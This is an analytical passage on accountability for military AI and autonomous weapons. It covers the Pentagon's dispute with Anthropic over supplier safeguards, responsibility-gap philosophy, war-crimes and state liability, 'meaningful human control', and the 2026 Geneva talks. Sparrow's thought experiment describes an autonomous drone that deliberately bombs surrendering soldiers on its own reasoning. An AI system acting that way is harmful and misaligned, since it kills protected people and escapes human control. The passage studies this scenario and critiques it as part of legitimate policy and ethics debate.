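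The Minab inquiry should be a good test of American logs, because a log of what was on commanders' screens could show whether they saw a warning about the school's record.

### Britain

Britain's standard for the human role is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, which quotes a British defence ministry publication of November 2024. Related British doctrine uses the term "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. "Oversight" could describe someone who watches a system without approving each attack, so the British wording isn't obviously stricter than the American "judgment". Under both countries' standards, officials decide what is appropriate.

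British targeting doctrine also has a legal adviser say whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser say whether it would be wise, according to War on the Rocks. This adds a second person whose job is to raise doubts, though both advisers may be looking at the same database record.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons, so the country will soon face the same questions about speed as the United States, but it may have less data to check its answers against. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the research charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. The charity campaigns on the subject, but its concern matters for auditing regardless of its politics, because even a ministry that logs every recommendation will count strikes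 on civilians as successes if it doesn't find out who died. The American programme on civilian harm was at least meant to collect that information, though the inspector general found it incomplete and commands have cut it back.

### Can a supplier act as a check?

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon then took actions against the company that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls coercive and unprecedented. On weapons, the dispute is partly about whether a system's maker may join other outsiders in limiting how an army uses it.

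The Pentagon's side has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's board. The presidential memorandum of June refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system troops depend on. A crew under missile attack should not discover that a contract clause makes its software reject a request. The memorandum also bars suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That helps auditors as well as commanders, because an unannounced update would leave them with test results for a model no longer in use.

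In the company's favor, "any lawful use" allows more than it seems to. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the secretary can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires. The law of war would still apply, but it contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. A limit in the contract stays in place when the department relaxes its own policy. The developer also knows a good deal about how its model fails, and if it expects a general-purpose language model to choose targets badly, it has a fair reason not to sell the model for that purpose. Companies in other industries refuse to certify products for uses they haven't tested.

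The two sides may have meant different things by "fully autonomous". Just Security notes that the directive's definitions became part of the dispute, but the 2023 text doesn't define that phrase. Its "autonomous" category includes a supervised gun that defends a ship against missiles, a use few people object to. A contract that barred the whole category would rule out that gun, while one that barred only unsupervised weapons would permit much more.

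The memorandum gives agencies a way to punish refusals, though its scope is debatable. The penalty applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum more broadly, as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. One refused clause might not count as a pattern, but a supplier's lawyers would probably not want to take the risk.

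A supplier's refusal is a weak audit. It happens before the sale and doesn't show whether a particular strike was sound. The supplier usually can't see classified operations, and it earns money from the customer it is supposed to restrain. The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that refuses, since by May it had signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. A refusal would not have caught the error at Minab, which was in the government's data.

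Suppliers could be more useful as a source of evidence. The Pentagon could require them to hand over their test results and known weaknesses, and to report any faults they find later. Suppliers could also have a protected route to the inspector general or Congress if officials ignore them. These measures would not let a company switch off a weapon, so they would be compatible with the June memorandum. However, the government would need enough independent testers to read what the companies sent.

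## Whether responsibility disappears or moves

Tests and logs can help explain why an automated weapon hit the wrong target, but they don't determine who should be held responsible. Since the 2000s, some philosophers have argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do. Their critics reply that people remain responsible, and that the greater danger is blaming the wrong people.

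### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A factory owner who runs a press with a broken guard meets both conditions. The developer of a learning machine decides how it learns, but not what it will have learned after months of use, and the operator usually can't read the resulting rules. Matthias concluded that nobody controls some of these machines well enough to deserve blame for what they do, so society must either stop using them or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

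Robert Sparrow applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an unmanned aircraft, run by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. No part has failed. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the machine does it, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

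1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can fairly answer for each death.
2. The programmer can't fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody has to answer for killing people, the army treats them like vermin.

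He gives two reasons for excusing the programmer. First, the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. Second, a really autonomous machine will sometimes do things its makers did not intend and could not predict, so blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commander gives the weapon its orders, but those orders don't determine what it attacks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish officers for a choice they didn't make and couldn't foresee.

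Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in the relevant way, sending it to war would raise the same moral worries as sending a person. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to be blamed for what they do.

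Sparrow is criticizing a machine far more independent than Patriot or Lavender. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another, and Sparrow's is a clear example. Lavender did not choose targets in his sense, because officers set the threshold and approved the names. His argument applies most closely to the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which apparently picked its own target.

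### Do the premises hold?

The claim about commanders looks weakest. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He hadn't pulled a trigger, and every report he had was misleading, but few people would think he was confused. Officers routinely answer for risks they accept on other people's behalf.

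The same reasoning can cover a machine whose individual errors nobody can predict. Suppose a commander launches 50 drones, and tests have shown that each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The commander can't say which drone will go wrong but knows that at least one probably will, and can fairly be held responsible for deciding that the mission was worth that risk. If nobody tested the drones, the commander doesn't know the risk, and launching them anyway is a different fault.

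Sparrow could reply that accepting responsibility is not the same as deserving blame. An officer might agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does, as a dog owner might agree to pay for any damage the dog does. If the weapon then does something that testing gave no reason to expect, punishing the officer still seems unfair. This reply works, but only for commanders who tested the weapon properly, set sensible limits and met something unforeseeable.

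The comparison between programmers and parents is also doubtful, because parents can't run their children through 3,000 trials, correct them overnight or choose what they can recognise. According to Ukrainian investigators, somebody trained the Zaporizhzhia drone's software to recognise petrol stations, and that person shares responsibility for an attack on one even without choosing the day or the town.

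In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), the political scientist Marcus Schulzke argues that developers, officers and civilian leaders can share responsibility for an autonomous weapon, since they all shape the conditions in which it operates. Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time, but even if no single person deserves all the blame, some people may still deserve part of it. The shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent either, since two guards who both fall asleep may each be fully to blame for the same theft.

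Many people can share real responsibility, though, without any of them facing consequences. The analysts, the commanders and the officials who let the civilian-harm team shrink could each say, with some truth, that the children in Minab would have lived if others had done their jobs.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, not whether someone is to blame each time it fails. Engineers design bridges to have a tolerable risk of collapse, and if a well-built bridge falls in a freak storm, the deaths are terrible, but nobody is to blame. Similarly, if a sound missile loses a fin to an undetectable crack and hits a farmhouse, most people would call the deaths an accident, and nobody concludes from this that missiles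 are forbidden.

Sparrow can distinguish a mechanical fault, such as a cracked fin, from a choice. His imaginary aircraft understood that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway. Today's image recognisers don't understand surrender, so if one mistakes a white flag for a rifle, the error is much more like a mechanical fault than a decision to kill prisoners. Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap is stronger the more a machine resembles a decision-maker, so it is rather weak for existing weapons. A narrower gap remains for harm that careful people could neither foresee nor prevent. Ordinary weapons leave that gap too, but learning systems may widen it because they fail in stranger ways.

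### Fewer mistakes and better records

One argument for automation doesn't depend on settling who is to blame. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it can wait until someone shoots, and it doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a US Army mental-health survey from the Iraq war, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

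In the same survey, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent civilian. Loyalty to comrades would not affect the record kept by a machine that logs everything its sensors detect. On this view, automation could make it easier to assign responsibility, because investigators would no longer depend on what the people involved are willing to say.

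Suppose soldiers carrying out 100 raids would wrongly kill ten civilians, and prosecutors could prove fault in four of those deaths. Machines carrying out the same raids would wrongly kill three, and nobody would be at fault. Sparrow's first premise favours the soldiers because someone can be blamed. A civilian who doesn't know whether she will be among the dead would probably prefer the machines. That is a strong objection to allowing a weapon only if someone can be blamed for the deaths it causes.

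This argument depends on the error rates, but no published comparison supports them. Arkin presented his claim as a research goal, not a description of existing weapons. Armies might also carry out more raids once fewer of their soldiers die in them. The record-keeping advantage depends on armies keeping the logs and letting someone outside the unit read them, which they often don't. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in streets where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in his reports in 2009, as long as it left the decision to him.

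Responsibility also gives people who expect to answer for mistakes a reason to look for them beforehand, which the example leaves out. If nobody answers for the three deaths, the maker has less reason to reduce the number to two.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing some of the force of a crash. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

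She develops the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the valve was closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had made serious mistakes, but some of those mistakes resulted from the panel's misleading display.

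This is not a responsibility gap, and the difference affects what should be done about it.

| Who was at fault | Who answers | Name for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A person with enough knowledge and control | That person | Accountability |
| A person with enough knowledge and control | Nobody | Impunity |
| Mainly designers or commanders | Mainly the operator | Moral crumple zone |
| Nobody, though the machine caused a wrong | Nobody | Responsibility gap |

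The remedy for a gap, if one exists, is a new rule or a ban. A crumple zone requires an investigation that extends beyond the person at the console, and impunity requires someone willing to enforce existing rules. Impunity and a gap can look the same from outside because nobody is held responsible in either case. When a government withholds an inquiry, as with Minab, people may start to say that the machine has made responsibility vanish, even though somebody knows who was at fault.

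The shootdowns fit Elish's pattern only in part, because the Army's board recommended a reprimand for one Patriot officer, while no one was held accountable for the Vincennes. Operators can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Her conviction was reasonable, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and had given one person the job of watching a car that almost never needed intervention, which people are known to do badly. Elish's idea is most useful for asking whether, of all the people who could have prevented the harm, those with the most power got the least blame.

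Crumple zones may appear because people are uncomfortable with a gap in responsibility. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who have suffered a wrong want someone to punish, and may settle on an unsuitable person if there is no suitable one. Someone who signs off on a machine's targets is an obvious choice, as is a supplier, though Palantir has said it was not responsible for the data behind the Minab strike. Adding an approver who has 20 seconds per target might shield an army's generals from much of the blame while doing little to protect civilians.

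### What the criminal law can reach

For most war crimes, the prosecution must prove what the accused intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Unless a provision says otherwise, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake about what a building is can therefore be a complete defence. International judges have sometimes accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal did so in the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, but held that negligence was not enough.

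Most failures in automated targeting look like negligence at worst. An analyst who wrongly believes that software has checked the age of a record doesn't intend to hit a school, or even know there is a risk of hitting one.

In 2015, without any AI involved, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby building that the Taliban held. Military investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict, but General Joseph Votel said that these were not war crimes because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges. Armies can choose to go further under their own codes. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

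Command responsibility can help fill this gap only if a subordinate committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to the negligence standard that the rest of the law lacks. But Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that a machine can't commit a crime because it has no intentions, so its commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

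A commander can still be guilty as the person who launched the attack. Suppose a drone model destroys three ambulances in a week, and the commander reads the reports and sends out more of the same drones with the same settings. If they destroy a fourth ambulance, the commander at least knew the risk. A prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the drone intended anything, just as with a landmine. Commanders are hardest to prosecute for the first ambulance, or when they never receive the reports. A broken feedback loop can therefore protect senior people from prosecution, which gives them less reason to fix it.

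### When no individual is guilty

A state can owe reparation even when no person is guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for wrongful acts by its own organs, including its armed forces, and must make full reparation whether or not anyone identifies a guilty soldier. Additional Protocol I likewise makes a state responsible for everything its forces do and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

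State responsibility has two limits. The state must have broken a rule, and it may not have done so if its forces took every feasible precaution and still made a reasonable mistake. The victims also need somewhere to bring a claim. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the case because US law doesn't allow such claims over the wartime combat activities of the armed forces. The court extended that protection to the companies, so the families couldn't claim over the ship's equipment either. The money they received in 1996 came from a settlement between the US and Iranian governments.

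In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the laws of war without any person having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the state should then answer for the violation. Her proposal treats the violation as a tort, a wrong for which someone owes compensation without necessarily having committed a crime. She compared this with industrial accidents, which pushed courts to make factory and railway owners pay for harm that no single worker had intended. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war whether the attack was lawful or not.

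Making the state pay for every civilian it kills by mistake would avoid most of the philosophical trouble, because nobody would have to decide whether a machine chose or malfunctioned. It could also change how much armies spend on checking targets. The Iran Air settlement works out at about $213,000 for each of the 290 dead. A half-hour check of every first-day target in Iran would have taken 500 staff hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. At the Iran Air rate, preventing one death would save the state about four times the cost of the whole check.

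Rich states might come to treat compensation as a fee for killing people, though, and a family can be paid without learning who decided what. An enemy might also put more civilians near its bases if each death cost the attacker money. The largest difficulty is that states would have to agree to Crootof's proposal. It is better seen as an addition to criminal law than as a replacement, since someone who deliberately kills civilians should go to prison even if the state pays.

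### Control or judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Many people take it to mean that a person must approve each attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines the phrase more precisely, with two conditions.

One condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the moral reasons that matter and to the relevant facts of the situation. For example, if a launcher site becomes an ambulance park, the system's behaviour has to change. The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

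The Minab strike failed this test even though people approved it. The target list didn't change when the building became a school, so tracking failed. If staff wrongly thought Maven would flag old records, they didn't understand the system, which makes tracing doubtful. A gun that shoots down missiles above an empty sea might pass without anyone approving a shot, provided that it stops for a helicopter and the ship's captain knows how it can fail. The account is harder to apply when people in the chain want different things. A system that responds perfectly to a commander's wish for speed may not respond to a lawyer's reasons for delay, so someone has to decide whose reasons count.

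The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the UN talks in 2018, the United States argued that more control does not always mean more judgment. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommendation has control over each strike but exercises hardly any judgment. A commander who thinks carefully about where and when to switch on an automatic defence may exercise more. This is a good point, and the officers who approved Lavender's names illustrate it. The standard's weakness, like that of the British one, is that officials decide what "appropriate" means.

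None of these standards comes with numbers. The table gives a plausible reading of what each would take in practice.

| | A person approves each attack | Tracking and tracing | "Appropriate" judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Enough reviewers for the busiest hour | People to keep data and settings up to date, and someone who understands the whole | Depends on the weapon; possibly one commander |
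| Time | Enough per target to consult an independent source | Mostly before use, and again when conditions change | Can all come before launch |
| Training | Recognising targets without the software | How the system fails, and one's own part in it | The weapon's functions and limits |
| Authority | To refuse without being punished for it | To change or stop the system | To decide where, when and whether to use it |

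Approving each attack properly takes many staff hours. In an invented example, software proposes 600 targets a day. Ten minutes for each takes 100 hours, and if one in ten needs another hour with an outside source, the total is 160 hours, or about seven reviewers on duty at all times. But targets don't arrive evenly. If half of them come within six hours, that period needs about 14 reviewers, and a force with seven would have to halve the time per target when mistakes are most likely. Under the American standard, a commander, a lawyer and an engineer could instead spend an afternoon deciding to let a weapon attack radars in one valley until midnight. That takes far fewer hours, and it may be a sound decision if nothing else in the valley looks like a radar.

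### The talks in Geneva after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers blinding lasers and some mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, after three years' work, an expert group adopted a list of elements for a possible instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records a description of the list by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The elements include a definition of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on accountability. In a separate session, also transcribed by the United Nations, he explained that the definition depends on what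 a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A Patriot battery might therefore meet the definition even when its crew had it in semi-automatic mode.

The GGE on LAWS had gone furthest on responsibility in its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), which stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft asked states to train operators in a weapon's limits, provide displays they can understand, reduce automation bias and investigate incidents. It also called for limits on a weapon's targets, area, running time and number of attacks. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) agreed with the principle but went further in a statement of 4 March, which argued that real accountability requires meaningful human control.

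The group cut some of the practical detail. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted losing guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France said several subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings, and how accountability would work in practice. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. The word "meaningful" has also lost support. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

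In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two restrictions that the draft lacked in July. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry commuters by the afternoon, while a tank remains a military object. The second restriction would also exclude converted buildings like the one in Minab from autonomous attack, although it wouldn't have applied to that strike because people approved it.

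The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its parties agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument and that the group would recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose this weaker verb because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

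Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating binding rules, and around 100 supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. In September, Russia held that existing law is enough, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that these weapons have humanitarian advantages. The United States wanted longer and more technical discussions of how existing law applies.

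Other countries fall between them and want to keep everyone in the talks. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but was ready to settle for less. India asked for time and warned against stigmatising new technology. China wanted a mandate that all could accept.

Counts of supporters differ because they measure support for different things. The Red Cross cites 163 states that in October backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which needn't be binding. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text.

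Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions seem fair. The parties have agreed on a definition after failing to do so for a decade, but the hardest questions about practice are still open, and any one state can veto the answers in 2028.

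Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russia's or America's consent, and could restore the paragraphs on training, testing and investigation. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, because a split could deepen the divisions. The United States and Russia never joined either of the earlier treaties. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, two of the main developers would still follow their own standards.
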